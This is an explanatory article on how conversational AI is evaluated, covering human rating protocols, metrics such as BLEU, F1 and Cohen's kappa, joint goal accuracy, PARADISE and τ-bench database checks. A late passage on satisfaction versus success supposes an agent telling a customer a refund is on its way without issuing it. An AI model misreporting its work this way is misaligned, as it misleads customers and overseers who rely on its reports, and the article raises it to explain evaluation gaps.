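# Automatic metrics and human judgement in the evaluation of conversational AI

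## What the scores measure and why evaluation was automated

Conversational AI is software that carries on a dialogue with a person in ordinary language, by text or voice. It includes telephone booking lines, customer-support assistants, voice assistants such as Alexa and general chatbots such as ChatGPT. Researchers can evaluate these systems using human ratings, the scores, labels or preferences given by people who read the conversations or take part in them. They can also compute automatic metrics, which are scores that need no person to judge the output at the time of scoring. Some automatic metrics count correct decisions. Others count the words that a system's reply shares with a reference response, a reply that a person wrote earlier. Since 2023, many scores have come from a model judge, a language model instructed to grade another system's output.

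A metric that counts the words a chatbot's reply shares with a stored sentence is a proxy for something else, usually what a careful reader or a satisfied user would report. Its validity is the degree to which it measures that. Human ratings are also proxies, since a paid rater reading a transcript is not the customer who needed help.

### Replies, conversations and outcomes

Suppose a traveller asks an airline's assistant to move a flight. An evaluator can assess a single reply (does it make sense to ask for the booking number now?), the whole conversation (did the assistant ask for it three times?) or the outcome (is the traveller on the new flight?). A good result on one does not guarantee a good result on another. The assistant could give polite, relevant replies throughout without changing the booking, or it could book the right flight after a clumsy exchange.

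What counts as good also depends on what the system is for. *Survey on evaluation methods for dialogue systems* (Deriu, Rodrigo and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes task-oriented systems, which book tables or look up bus times, from question-answering systems and from conversational agents for open-ended talk. A booking system should reach the goal in as few turns as possible, whereas most designers of social chatbots want long conversations, so the number of turns is easy to count but can't be scored the same way for both. Researchers can check whether a booking system completed its task, but open-ended talk has no task to check, which is a large part of why its evaluation has proved so hard to automate.

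### How people rate conversations

In the cheapest human protocol, a rater reads a fixed piece of dialogue with one reply from the system and scores the reply for qualities such as fluency or appropriateness, often on a Likert scale from 1 to 5. *Towards Unified Dialogue System Evaluation* (2020) calls this static evaluation, as opposed to interactive evaluation, where the rater chats with the system. Static evaluation costs less because the rater only has to read, but the rater never sees what the system would have done next.

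In the live protocol, a person talks with the system and then fills in a questionnaire. Researchers used to do this in laboratories, with set tasks and a supervisor in the room, and they have also done it in the field. Deriu and colleagues describe a challenge whose organisers routed evening calls about Pittsburgh bus times to the competing systems and asked callers for feedback at the end. Laboratory studies give researchers more control but are less realistic. Field trials have real users, but what those users want may not match the research question, and other groups can rarely repeat the trials. Most studies now use crowdworkers, people who do small paid tasks online.

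In pairwise protocols, a judge compares two replies or two conversations and picks the better one. The usual argument for them, which appears in *Beyond User Self-Reported Likert Scale Ratings* (2020), is that picking the better of two doesn't require a judge to hold the same standard from one dialogue to the next, as rating each dialogue out of 5 does. The drawback is that a preference shows only which chatbot is better, and both may be bad.

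*Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem* (Smith, Hsu and colleagues, 2022) showed how much the choice of protocol matters by testing four related chatbots under several protocols. In one, a crowdworker chatted and at every turn picked one of two candidate replies, each from a different model. In another, the worker read two finished conversations and answered questions such as "Who would you prefer to talk to for a long conversation?" In a third, the worker chatted with a single model, marked each reply as it came, and scored the model from 1 to 5 at the end. Each side spoke six times. The table shows how often BlenderBot, a 2.7-billion-parameter model that the researchers expected to win, beat three opponents on the preference question. For the single-model protocols, the researchers calculated win rates by repeatedly sampling ratings of the two models and comparing them.

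| Opponent | Pick a reply at each turn | Pick between two conversations | Mark each reply of one model | Score one model at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model, no minimum reply length | 74% | 77% | 55% | 58% |
| Smaller model, 90 million parameters | 49% | 56% | 59% | 60% |
| Same size, no training on dialogue | 93% | 70% | 64% | 71% |

BlenderBot's win rate against the model without dialogue training is 93% or 64%, depending on the evaluation method. The researchers suggest, plausibly, that a senseless reply is obvious to someone who is in the middle of a conversation and sees a sensible alternative next to it. They also suspect that long replies stand out more when a worker sees both versions together, so the pairwise figures in the top row may partly reflect a preference for length. They treat a higher win rate as evidence of a more sensitive protocol, but this holds only if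 the expected winner is actually better. That is doubtful for the comparison with the smaller model, because earlier work found no significant difference between the two when raters read conversations that each model had held with itself.

Two other results from the same experiment are relevant to questionnaires. Single-model scores depended heavily on the day of collection, perhaps because different workers took part, so the team had to run all four models at once. It is therefore hard to compare a new system with one scored months earlier unless evaluators run the old system again alongside it. Workers' final scores also correlated more strongly with their ratings of later turns than of earlier ones, which suggests that people remember the end of a chat best.

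### Why researchers automated

The argument for automation came from machine translation. In *BLEU* (2002), Papineni, Roukos and colleagues complained that human evaluations could take weeks or months and that the labour could not be reused for the next version of a system. Developers were changing their systems daily and needed to reject bad ideas quickly. The paper's proposed metric, BLEU, counts the words and short word sequences that a translation shares with translations by people. Once those reference translations exist, each further run takes almost no extra work. Dialogue researchers later borrowed BLEU and similar word-overlap metrics, such as ROUGE, which came from summarisation.

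A team developing a chatbot may have dozens of candidate versions that differ in their settings or training data. Mehri, Choi and colleagues (2022) point out in *Report from the NSF Future Directions Workshop on Automatic Evaluation of Dialog* that human evaluation is too expensive to be practical for tuning and choosing among them. An automatic metric can quickly narrow these to a few versions for people to rate. The workshop's participants wanted metrics to supplement human evaluation in this way and did not expect them to replace it.

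Training a system on scores requires scoring far more outputs than anyone will pay people to read. *Why We Need New Evaluation Metrics for NLG* (Novikova, Dušek and colleagues, 2017) examines three text generators, one of which was trained with BLEU and ROUGE in its objective. A high BLEU score is weaker evidence of quality for such a system than for one that never trained on BLEU, because the training optimised the score itself.

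Repeatability is another reason to automate evaluation. A word-overlap program run twice on the same text with the same settings returns the same number. Human ratings are less consistent. Mehri and colleagues cite work in which ratings of the same utterance often differed significantly, and a case where one annotator's scores changed with mood. *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (2026) singles out human evaluations as especially hard to reproduce because of missing documentation. Automation solves only part of the problem, since *Reproducibility Issues for BERT-based Evaluation Metrics* (2022) points to reproducibility problems with BLEU as well. A repeatable score can also be invalid. A program that gave every reply 7 out of 10 would be perfectly repeatable but would not measure quality. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites a study of two small model judges whose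 scores were highly repeatable but only weakly correlated with those of a human panel.

Researchers adopted automatic scoring early and still rely on it. Up to 60% of research on natural language generation (the study of systems that write text, including dialogue) relied on automatic metrics in 2012–2015, according to a survey cited by Novikova and colleagues. *Automatic Metrics in Natural Language Generation* (2024) cites a further rise of almost 25% in their use between 2016 and 2019, and surveys in which almost half the papers used only automatic metrics.

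The largest count of evaluation methods is *What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (Yang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026), which used language models to extract the methods from 14,171 conference papers of 2020–2025 and kept 3,334 on text generation, about a quarter of them on dialogue. About 95% of the papers kept used automatic metrics. Human evaluation fell from 51% of papers to 43%, while the use of language models as judges rose from under 1% before 2023 to 46% in 2025. These figures are approximate because language models did the extraction. When the models and human readers agreed that a paper was about text generation, they agreed on its use of automatic metrics 92.5% of the time. Model judges have not simply replaced human evaluation, since papers with a model judge were 1.28 times as likely to report human evaluation as papers without one, after adjustment for year, task and conference.

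Of the 679 papers in the study that used a model judge, only 254 compared its scores with human ratings. In a sample of 50 papers, two annotators agreed that for only 21% of the 183 metrics had authors said what the metric was supposed to measure. BLEU, accuracy and F1 were among the most common metrics the study counted, and in most of the sampled papers readers have to guess which quality such a score represents.

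### What a label costs

The clearest prices come from a task other than dialogue. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026) had German TikTok comments labelled for whether they were hostile to immigrants. Six crowdworkers, paid £9 an hour, labelled 5,000 comments for $416 including platform fees, or $0.083 each. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 labelled 25,974 for $28, or $0.001 each.

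That is a ratio of about eighty to one. It excludes $6.14 for a model that filtered the comments by topic beforehand and the cost of designing the guidelines shared by both kinds of annotator. The prices date from late 2025. Some comments had more than one reader, so the 8.3 cents per comment works out to about 5 cents per judgement (3,800 comments had one reader, 950 had three and 250 had all six, making 8,150 judgements). The team still used human labels rather than GPT-5.2's as the standard for its tests.

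A conversation takes longer to rate than a TikTok comment. In the single-model protocol of Smith and colleagues, crowdworkers spent 4.39 hours on each chatbot for an average of 68 usable conversations, or nearly four minutes per conversation. At the hourly pay in the TikTok study (about $12), each conversation would cost about 80 cents, or about a dollar with a similar platform fee. This estimate is rough because it combines two unrelated studies, but it suggests that a rated conversation costs roughly ten times as much as a crowd label for a short comment. Clinicians' time costs even more. The number of human ratings a cheap metric can save depends on how closely it matches them, which can't be judged from its price.

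### Accuracy, precision, recall and F1

Many automatic metrics apply to decisions. For example, a support assistant may have to decide, for each incoming message, whether to hand the customer to a human colleague. Suppose people have marked 50 out of 1,000 messages as needing a handover.

One assistant never hands customers over to a human agent. It is right about 950 of 1,000 messages, so its accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, is 95%, but it fails all 50 customers who needed help.

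Another assistant hands over 100 messages to a person. Of these, 40 are from customers who needed a person (true positives, TP) and 60 are from customers who didn't (false positives, FP). The assistant fails to hand over 10 messages from customers who needed a person (false negatives, FN) and correctly keeps the remaining 890 (true negatives, TN).

| Score | Formula | Never hands over | Hands over 100 |
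|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / all decisions | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | undefined | 0.40 |
| Recall | TP / (TP + FN) | 0 | 0.80 |
| F1 | 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) | 0 | 0.53 |
| Cohen's kappa | (observed − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) | 0 | 0.50 |

An assistant that never hands over a customer has an accuracy of 95%, because 95% of the messages need no handover. Precision is the share of handovers that were right, and recall is the share of customers in need whom the assistant caught. Either is easy to raise alone. For example, an assistant that hands over every customer has a recall of 1 but a precision of 0.05. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which stays close to the lower value. This assistant's F1 is therefore 0.095, whereas an ordinary average would be 0.525.

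F1 also has flaws, and Powers (2015), in *What the F-measure doesn't measure*, calls it unsuitable for most contexts. It ignores true negatives. If the same 40 hits, 60 false alarms and 10 misses came from 10,000 messages instead of 1,000, accuracy would rise to 99.3% but F1 would stay at 0.53. F1 also weighs precision and recall equally, even though a missed handover may leave someone without help and a needless one wastes only a few minutes of staff time. The general form, (β² + 1)PR / (β²P + R), where P is precision and R is recall, lets a team choose the weight. With β = 2, which favours recall, the second assistant scores 0.67. Choosing β means judging how serious each kind of error is, and so does reporting plain F1, which sets β to 1.

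When there are several classes, macro averaging computes F1 for each class and takes the plain mean, so the rare class counts as much as the common one. The second assistant has an F1 of 0.53 for handover and 0.96 for no handover, which gives a macro average of 0.75. Micro averaging pools the decisions for all classes before computing F1, so the common class has the most influence on the score, and the same assistant gets 0.93.

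All of these scores concern the decision to hand over, and no entry in the table measures whether the customer's problem was resolved afterwards.

### Token F1: the same formula on words

Researchers also use the F1 formula to compare a reply with a reference response. A program lower-cases both texts, strips the punctuation and counts the words they share. Precision is the proportion of the reply's words that occur in the reference, and recall is the proportion of the reference's words that occur in the reply. Token F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall.

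If the reference is "i have two dogs", the reply "i have two cats" matches three of the four words, so its precision, recall and token F1 are all 0.75. The reply "yes, a pair of puppies" is much closer in meaning but scores 0 because it shares no words with the reference. Exact match gives 1 for an identical answer and 0 for anything else, so both replies score 0.

Repeated words can inflate precision. Papineni and colleagues give the example of a "translation" that consists of the word "the" seven times, scored against the reference "The cat is on the mat". All seven words occur in the reference, so naive precision is perfect. They therefore count a word only as often as the reference contains it, which lowers the score to 2/7. Token F1 usually counts repeated words in the same way.

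The handover assistant's classification F1 and the dog owner's token F1 use the same formula but measure different things. The first scores decisions that a person has marked right or wrong. The second scores words, and the "right" words are the ones that somebody happened to write. A false positive is a needless handover in the first case but may be a good synonym in the second. Papers report both as "F1", so readers have to check which is meant.

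This problem affects translation less, because the source sentence determines most of what a good translation must contain. Mehri and colleagues stress that many different replies can suit the same point in a dialogue. Extra references help somewhat, but they cannot cover every acceptable answer to a question like "Do you have any pets?"

### Agreement with people

Researchers commonly use Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, to measure how well a metric's labels match human labels. The assistant with 100 handovers agrees with the human labels on 93% of messages. But people chose handover for 5% of messages and the assistant for 10%, so two raters choosing at random at those rates would both pick handover 0.5% of the time and both pick no handover 85.5% of the time, for a chance agreement of 86%. Kappa is therefore (0.93 − 0.86) / (1 − 0.86) = 0.50, halfway between chance and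 perfect agreement. The assistant that never hands over agrees with the human labels on 95% of messages, exactly what chance would give, so its kappa is 0.

Agreement can look weaker when measured by kappa than as a raw percentage. In the TikTok study, an expert relabelled 120 comments and agreed with the crowd majority on 88.3% of them, with a kappa of 0.73. In the sample by Yang and colleagues, the two annotators who checked what metrics were for agreed on 77.6%, with a kappa of 0.49.

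For scores on a scale, researchers use correlation. Pearson's r measures how closely two sets of scores fit a straight line. Spearman's correlation replaces each score with its rank, so it measures only how closely the two orders agree. It is 1 when the orders are the same, −1 when one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 when they are unrelated. Without ties, it equals 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of items and d is the difference between an item's two ranks. If people rank five replies 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and a metric ranks them 2, 1, 3, 5, 4, the squared differences sum to 4 and the correlation is 0.8.

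Correlation is a weaker test than agreement. A model judge that always scored one point below the human raters would correlate with them perfectly but never give the same score. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) tested 54 model judges, and 36 reached a correlation of 0.80 or more with human scores. Only 27 of those 36 then passed a test based on kappa, which used agreement among human annotators (an average kappa of 0.801) as the benchmark.

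### Single replies and whole systems

A correlation also depends on which scores researchers correlate. Suppose several systems each answer the same prompts. To calculate a response-level correlation, as *Evaluating Whether LLMs Can Reliably Connect the DOTs?* (2026) defines it, researchers correlate the metric's scores for the systems' answers to each prompt with the human scores, then average these correlations over all prompts. To calculate a system-level correlation, they average each system's metric and human scores over all prompts, then correlate those averages.

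A metric can agree with human judgement much more closely at the system level than at the sentence level. *On conducting better validation studies of automatic metrics in natural language generation* (2019) reports that, for translation into English, BLEU had system-level correlations above 0.9 and sentence-level ones below 0.5. Novikova and colleagues tested 21 metrics on sentences generated for restaurant and hotel dialogue systems. Average metric scores seemed to be related to average human ratings. But when the researchers compared the two sentence by sentence, separately for each system and dataset, no metric reached a moderate Spearman correlation, and the highest was 0.33.

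A metric that is unreliable on single replies can still rank systems correctly, mainly because averaging reduces random error. Suppose each of system A's replies is 0.2 points better than system B's, and the metric's score for each reply has a random error with a standard deviation of 1 point. On a single pair of replies, A gets the higher score about 56% of the time. Averaging over 1,000 replies from each system reduces the standard deviation of the error in the difference to about 0.045 points, so A gets the higher average practically every time.

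Low response-level correlations also have other causes. Crowdworkers in the restaurant and hotel study agreed with each other only moderately, which limits how well any metric can match their ratings. They also rated most sentences as good, and the metrics were noticeably better at detecting the few bad ones than at ranking the rest. A metric with a poor overall correlation may therefore still be useful for flagging bad sentences.

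Averaging scores over many replies does not remove an error that is always in the same direction. If a metric gives higher scores to long replies, a long-winded system keeps its advantage however many replies are scored. For example, in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), several model judges and human raters scored the same 300 replies for traits such as guardedness and deference. Correlations on single replies ranged from 0.14 to 0.60. Averaging by model raised them substantially, but the judges remained poor substitutes for human raters on deference.

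System-level correlations rest on very few points, so one terrible system that everybody ranks last can inflate Pearson's r by itself. *The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level* (2021) discusses this problem, which earlier work on translation had raised. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026), five model judges decided 4,000 contests among nine systems. On single verdicts, their median kappa with human votes was only 0.217. Two of the judges nevertheless ranked the systems almost as people did, with a Kendall correlation (which compares the order of every pair of systems) of 0.889, while another judge's correlation was 0.167. With only nine systems, the rankings alone could not show whether a judge's disagreements with people were random or systematic.

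Whether a metric must match human judgement on each reply or only on average depends on its use. Papineni and colleagues wrote that BLEU "only needs to match human judgment when averaged over a test corpus", which is reasonable for choosing between two finished systems. But a program that picks which of several replies to send relies on the score of each reply, and so does training. In training, random errors partly average out over many steps, but a systematic error, such as a bias towards longer replies, does not, and the system learns to write longer replies.

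## Booking and support assistants: component accuracy and user satisfaction

Accuracy, precision, recall and F1 suit booking and support assistants better than they suit other chatbots, because many of the decisions these systems make have one right answer. For example, if a customer asks for a train on Saturday, the system should record Saturday as the day of travel.

Before language models handled the whole task, most booking assistants were pipelines of separate components. Suppose a customer types "Book a cheap Italian place in the centre on Friday, table for seven". A language-understanding component identifies the request as a restaurant booking (intent classification) and extracts the details (slot filling), which here are cheap, Italian, centre, Friday and a party of seven. A dialogue state tracker keeps a running record of these values, so that "actually, make it Saturday" three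 turns later changes only the day. A policy component uses the record and a database search to decide what to do next, and a generation component puts the decision into words.

Researchers score intent classification with accuracy if each message has a single intent and with F1 if it may have several. They score slot filling with F1. Suppose a booking request contains five details, and the component labels the party size, "seven", as the time but gets the other four right. It then has four true positives, one false positive (the time) and one false negative (the party size), so its precision, recall and slot F1 are all 0.80.

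### Joint goal accuracy

The two usual scores for a state tracker are slot accuracy, the share of individual slots with the right value, and joint goal accuracy, the share of turns at which every slot in the record is right.

Joint goal accuracy is much lower because small error rates compound. If a task has ten slots and the tracker gets each one right 95% of the time, independently of the others, it gets all ten right only about 60% of the time (0.95^10). To get all ten right 90% of the time, it would need about 99% accuracy on each slot.

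Published results show the same gap. *Is Your Goal-Oriented Dialog Model Performing Really Well?* (Takanobu, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) gives results for the tracker SUMBT on MultiWOZ, a collection of about 10,400 dialogues on tasks such as finding restaurants and trains. SUMBT gets 96.4% of slots right but only 46.7% of whole records, about what 21 slots with independent errors would produce. Real errors aren't independent, since they cluster in difficult conversations and persist from turn to turn. If a tracker records the wrong area at the second of eight turns and never corrects it, that one mistake reduces its joint goal accuracy for the conversation to 1 in 8.

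The strictness of joint goal accuracy is reasonable up to a point, since a search with one wrong constraint can return the wrong restaurant. But the metric penalizes a wrong price range that the customer notices and corrects as much as a wrong day that ends up in the booking.

### PARADISE

Component scores also do not show how much each kind of error matters to the customer. In an earlier comparison of two Italian train-timetable systems, one system asked callers to confirm each detail and succeeded more often, but its conversations were about twice as long. The researchers could not tell whether the extra success was worth the extra time.

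In *PARADISE* (1997), Walker, Litman and colleagues proposed using customers' satisfaction to decide how much each measure of a system's performance should count. The evaluator first lists the facts that the caller and the system must exchange, such as the departure city (Torino), arrival city (Milano), part of the day (evening) and time (8 p.m.). The evaluator then compares the values exchanged in each conversation with the correct ones, and measures task success as Cohen's kappa (κ) between the two over a set of conversations.

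The evaluator can estimate chance agreement by squaring each value's share of the answer key and adding the squares. Correcting for chance makes scores on an easy task with few possible answers comparable to scores on a hard one. A misunderstanding that the caller and the system clear up does not lower kappa, but it adds to the costs, which include the number of turns, the time taken, speech recognition failures and repair utterances.

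The performance of a system is then

Performance = α × N(κ) − Σ wᵢ × N(cᵢ)

where each cᵢ is a cost, and α and the wᵢ are weights. N converts each measure to standard deviations above or below its mean, so that seconds and turns become comparable. To find the weights, evaluators ask users to fill in a satisfaction survey and run a multiple linear regression that predicts their answers from task success and costs. Once they have the weights, they can in principle stop asking users and calculate satisfaction from the logs.

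The 1997 paper illustrates the method with invented data for 16 imaginary callers. The regression kept two predictors, with a weight of 0.40 on kappa and −0.78 on the number of repair utterances. Together they explained 92% of the variance in satisfaction, but because the data were invented, this figure is not evidence about real users. The system that completed fewer tasks scored higher overall because it needed far fewer repairs, although the difference was not statistically significant. Walker and colleagues warned against applying weights from one system or task to another.

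Real users were harder to predict. In *Evaluating Competing Agent Strategies for a Voice Email Agent*, Walker, Hindle and colleagues applied the method to Elvis, which read people their email over the phone. In *Empirically Evaluating an Adaptable Spoken Dialogue System*, Litman and Pan applied it to TOOT, a telephone service for American train times. In the table, recognition is the share of the caller's meaning that the system understood correctly.

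| System | Data | Fitted performance function | Variance in satisfaction explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elvis | 12 users, 36 dialogues | 0.63 N(recognition) − 0.32 N(user turns) | 42% |
| TOOT | 20 users, 80 dialogues | 0.45 N(recognition) + 0.33 N(task success) − 0.14 N(elapsed time) | 55% |

These percentages correspond to respectable correlations of about 0.65 and 0.74 between predicted and reported satisfaction, but the researchers fitted and evaluated the weights on the same dialogues. In a stricter test that Deriu and colleagues describe, researchers fitted the model on 90% of the data and tested it on the rest, where it explained about half of the variance. Results varied a good deal when models were fitted on one system and tested on another, and the method failed to distinguish between groups of users.

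The Elvis function doesn't include task success, but the email users may well have cared about it. They completed the task in 33 of 36 dialogues, and a regression can't estimate the effect of something that hardly varies. Success mattered with TOOT, where failures were common. Callers who could change how TOOT ran the conversation succeeded 80% of the time and reported an average satisfaction of 31.6 out of 40, compared with 55% and 26.7 for callers who couldn't.

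The large weight on recognition also needs some caution. TOOT's satisfaction score was the sum of eight answers, including one to the question "Did the system understand what you said?", so part of the correlation is built into the questionnaire. The researchers also had to measure recognition by hand, by listening to the recordings and comparing them with the logs.

### Why a better component may not help

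PARADISE evaluates the whole conversation, whereas most research on pipelines improves one component at a time and reports that component's score, in the hope that good components make a good system. Takanobu and colleagues tested this by assembling 16 systems from published components and running them on the same 1,000 customer goals, such as finding a Japanese restaurant in the centre and getting its phone number. The customer was simulated using hand-written rules. A conversation succeeded only if, within 20 turns, the system offered a place that met every constraint and supplied everything the customer asked for.

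The comparison of the four state trackers is the clearest, because the researchers put each one into a system with the same policy and generation component.

| State tracker | Slot accuracy | Joint goal accuracy | Success of the whole system |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMER | 95.5% | 48.8% | 17.3% |
| TRADE | 96.9% | 48.6% | 22.4% |
| SUMBT | 96.4% | 46.7% | 27.8% |
| MDBT | 89.5% | 15.6% | 18.8% |

COMER has the best joint goal accuracy, meaning it gets the whole record right most often, but the lowest success rate. MDBT's accuracy is less than a third of COMER's, yet its system succeeds about as often. The gap between TRADE and SUMBT is nearly three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

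The reversal was even larger for generation components. A neural network called SCLSTM scored 51.6 on BLEU, against 33.1 for a program that retrieved a suitable sentence from the dialogue collection. In otherwise identical systems, however, the success rate was 43.0% with the network and 80.9% with the retrieval program. Component and system rankings did sometimes agree. Of two language-understanding components, the one with the higher slot F1 (84.3 against 81.9) also gave the higher success rate (80.9% against 77.6%).

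A component's accuracy can fail to predict how well the conversation goes for several reasons. One is that the component may leave out information that the next one needs. The four trackers recorded the customer's constraints but not the intent, so the policy had no information that, for example, the customer wanted to confirm a booking time. When the researchers replaced the trackers with a language-understanding component that also labelled intents, followed by a simple rule-based tracker, success rose to 80.9%.

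Component tests also tend to supply correct input. When researchers score a policy turn by turn, they give it the true state of the conversation. In use, the policy receives the tracker's output, which may be wrong, and its own earlier mistakes affect what the customer says next. TSCP, a single model that handled the whole task, succeeded in 45.3% of cases in turn-by-turn tests and 11.8% in full conversations. In one sample dialogue, a system missed the price range, and the simulated customer then asked for the postcode repeatedly until the conversation failed.

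Takanobu and colleagues suggest that leaving a phone number out of a generated reply does more harm than clumsy wording, and BLEU mostly measures wording. They also attribute some of the mismatch among trackers to labelling errors in MultiWOZ.

All these success rates come from tests with a simulated customer. When 100 crowdworkers tried five of the systems, the best one still ranked first, but its success rate fell from 80.9% to 62%, and the SUMBT system rose from last place to second. The experiment is good evidence that component scores can mislead developers, but weaker evidence about which components serve people best.

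### Checking the database

A current support agent is often a single language model that talks to the customer and calls software tools to look up orders, change flights or issue refunds. Evaluators may have no slots or tracker to score, but they can look at what the agent did.

*τ-bench* (2024) is the best-known test of this kind. A language model plays a customer with written instructions, for example to change a flight, and the agent must help while following the company's policy. At the end, a program compares the company's database with the state it should be in. It also checks that the agent's messages contain any information the customer needed. The agent scores 1 if it passes both checks and 0 otherwise, so an agent that changes the flight but omits a required price gets 0. The original test has 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks.

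τ-bench has several successors. According to *MUA-RL* (2025), τ²-bench added 114 telecom tasks in which the customer can also use tools. The maintainers released τ³-bench in March 2026 with corrected tasks, voice conversations and a banking domain, according to systems-analysis.ru's *τ-bench* entry. *When Interfaces Speak* (2026) keeps the database check but has the agent build an on-screen form for the customer to fill in. The paper contrasts this check with ToolSandbox, which also scores intermediate steps and penalises forbidden ones.

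The database comparison is attractive because nobody has to judge the conversation. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) praises it for "eliminating subjectivity in outcome assessment". The comparison costs almost nothing, but running the conversations can be expensive. On Princeton HAL's *TAU-bench Retail* leaderboard, with models from 2024 and early 2025, one run through the 115 tasks cost between $6.80 and $1,135, or from 6 cents to nearly $10 per conversation. The most expensive model completed 70.4% of the tasks, while a model that cost $46 completed 72.2%.

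An objective check can still be wrong. In some airline tasks, the customer asks for a refund that the policy forbids, so the correct final database is unchanged. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) found that an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail ones. A real customer would want to hear why there was no refund. The check can also fail an agent whose customer might be content, because it accepts only one final state.

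### Success and satisfaction in 2025 and 2026

TOOT's callers were more satisfied when they got the right train. It is less clear whether this holds for language-model agents, and the newer studies have conflicting results.

*AURA* (2025) showed people pairs of τ-bench conversations and found evidence that both task completion and the way an agent handles the conversation matter for satisfaction. When two airline agents each completed 26% of tasks, people tended to prefer the one with better scores for handling the conversation. When two retail agents had the same conversation scores but completed 15% and 36% of tasks, completion was still a strong predictor of satisfaction.

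A larger study, *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026), found almost no connection between passing the automatic check and users' ratings. It replaced τ-bench's simulated customer with 451 crowdworkers, who worked through all 165 tasks with the same agent and then rated it. They judged 70.6% of the conversations that failed the check to be successful, compared with 67% of those that passed. They judged the other 33% of passing conversations to be unsuccessful or only partly successful. Their ratings of efficiency and overall quality also barely differed between the two groups.

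Some of this disagreement comes from the survey, which included the answer "No (policy issue)" for cases where the agent had correctly explained that the rules forbade the request. In such a case, the agent can pass the database check while the customer truthfully reports that the task wasn't done.

Bodhwani, Tran and Wei (2026), in *GAUGE*, reached a similar result with readers in place of participants. Three people rated 150 τ²-bench transcripts without knowing the outcomes. They agreed well with each other, but the correlation between their satisfaction ratings and task success was −0.147, close enough to zero to be due to chance. Of the 40 conversations they rated as satisfying, 23 (57.5%) had failed, compared with 57.3% of the whole sample. With only 40 conversations, the true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from 42% to 72%, but nothing suggests that conversations rated as satisfying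 were more likely to have succeeded. Ratings of helpfulness and clarity were no better at predicting success.

Zhou and colleagues criticise the database check for missing what people value, while Bodhwani and colleagues argue that satisfaction ratings don't show what the agent actually did. Each team is probably right about some of the cases. The do-nothing agent shows that the check can pass bad service. But neither the crowdworkers nor the readers could see the database, so an agent that said "your refund is on its way" and never issued one would look fine to them. Finding out how often each measure was wrong would require checking the disputed conversations by hand against the policy and the database.

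Hidden failures may also explain the difference from TOOT. A caller in 1999 usually noticed when the system misheard "Chicago", but 96.5% of the 1,485 failed conversations that Bodhwani and colleagues examined in a larger set ended normally, with no sign of a breakdown. Ratings seem to depend heavily on what the rater can see. The overall failure rate was 40.2%. It was 20% among conversations accepted by a model judge that saw the customer's goal and the agent's tool calls, and 32.7% among those accepted by a model judge that read only the dialogue.

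If customers are satisfied because they wrongly believe the job is done, their satisfaction should fall when they find out. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tested this with agents that operate websites on a user's behalf. Satisfaction with failed tasks averaged 3.55 out of 5 when the agent reported back and 2.39 after the user checked the site. A survey at the end of a chat may therefore give quite different results from one a week later, when the refund has or hasn't arrived. The users in the study were simulated by language models, so the size of the drop may not carry over to people. The later rating was also flawed, because some users who had asked only for a draft marked the agent down when they found the site unchanged, even though it had stopped where they told it to.

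Companies with live customers seldom have a correct final database to compare with, so they rely on indirect measures. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes a card-management agent whose developers tracked the self-service rate and a recommendation score, which is the percentage of surveyed customers who would recommend the service minus the percentage who wouldn't. Neither measures the agent's decisions alone. The self-service rate can rise because customers give up. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (2026) points out that survey answers reflect the whole journey, including any handover to a human colleague. Customers may well leave a good score after a colleague solves a problem that the assistant didn't.

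## The 2016 test of word-overlap metrics on Twitter and Ubuntu conversations

A chatbot for small talk has no booking to complete and no database for an evaluator to check. In the early 2010s, developers therefore compared chatbots' replies with human ones, using BLEU and METEOR from machine translation and ROUGE from summarisation. Translation metrics were a natural choice because some early chatbots were translation systems. In 2011, Ritter and colleagues built one that "translated" a tweet into a reply, and evaluated it with BLEU and human ratings. Later teams kept using BLEU, usually with a single reference response for each conversation.

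*How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System* (Liu, Lowe and colleagues, 2016) tested whether these scores agree with people's opinions of the replies. Agreement was weak for casual chat and absent for technical support. Mehri and colleagues trace the current interest in better dialogue metrics to that paper.

### How the metrics compare two replies

BLEU works with n-grams, which are sequences of n consecutive words. For each n, the precision pₙ is the share of the reply's n-grams that also occur in the reference, and repeats count only as often as the reference contains them. BLEU-N takes the geometric mean of the precisions for lengths 1 to N and multiplies it by a brevity penalty, BP:

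BLEU-N = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(1/N)

BP is 1 if the reply is at least as long as the reference. Otherwise it is e^(1 − r/c), where r is the length of the reference and c is the length of the reply.

The reply "i have two cats" shares three of its four words and two of its three word pairs with the earlier reference, "i have two dogs", so its BLEU-2 is √(0.75 × 0.67), or 0.71. The reply "i have" has perfect precision but is only half as long as the reference, so the penalty cuts its score from 1 to 0.37. BLEU-4, the most common version, gives "i have two cats" a score of 0, because its only four-word sequence doesn't match and one zero makes the product zero. This rarely matters in translation, where researchers pool the counts over a whole test set. For single replies, most programs avoid the zeros by adding a small constant, a method called smoothing.

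METEOR matches synonyms, paraphrases and words with the same stem, as well as identical words. It then combines precision and recall, and lowers the score if the matches are scattered. The 2016 test used the ROUGE-L version of ROUGE, which finds the longest series of words that occurs in the same order in both texts, even with other words in between, and computes an F-score from its length.

Embedding metrics compare meanings instead of spellings. A word embedding is a list of numbers that a program learns from the company a word keeps in a large body of text, so "dogs" and "puppies" get similar lists. Liu and colleagues tested three ways of using them:

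- Greedy matching pairs each word with the most similar word in the other text and averages the similarities.
- Embedding average compares the mean of all the word embeddings in one text with the mean in the other.
- Vector extrema keeps only the most extreme value in each position of the lists, which gives unusual words more influence than common ones.

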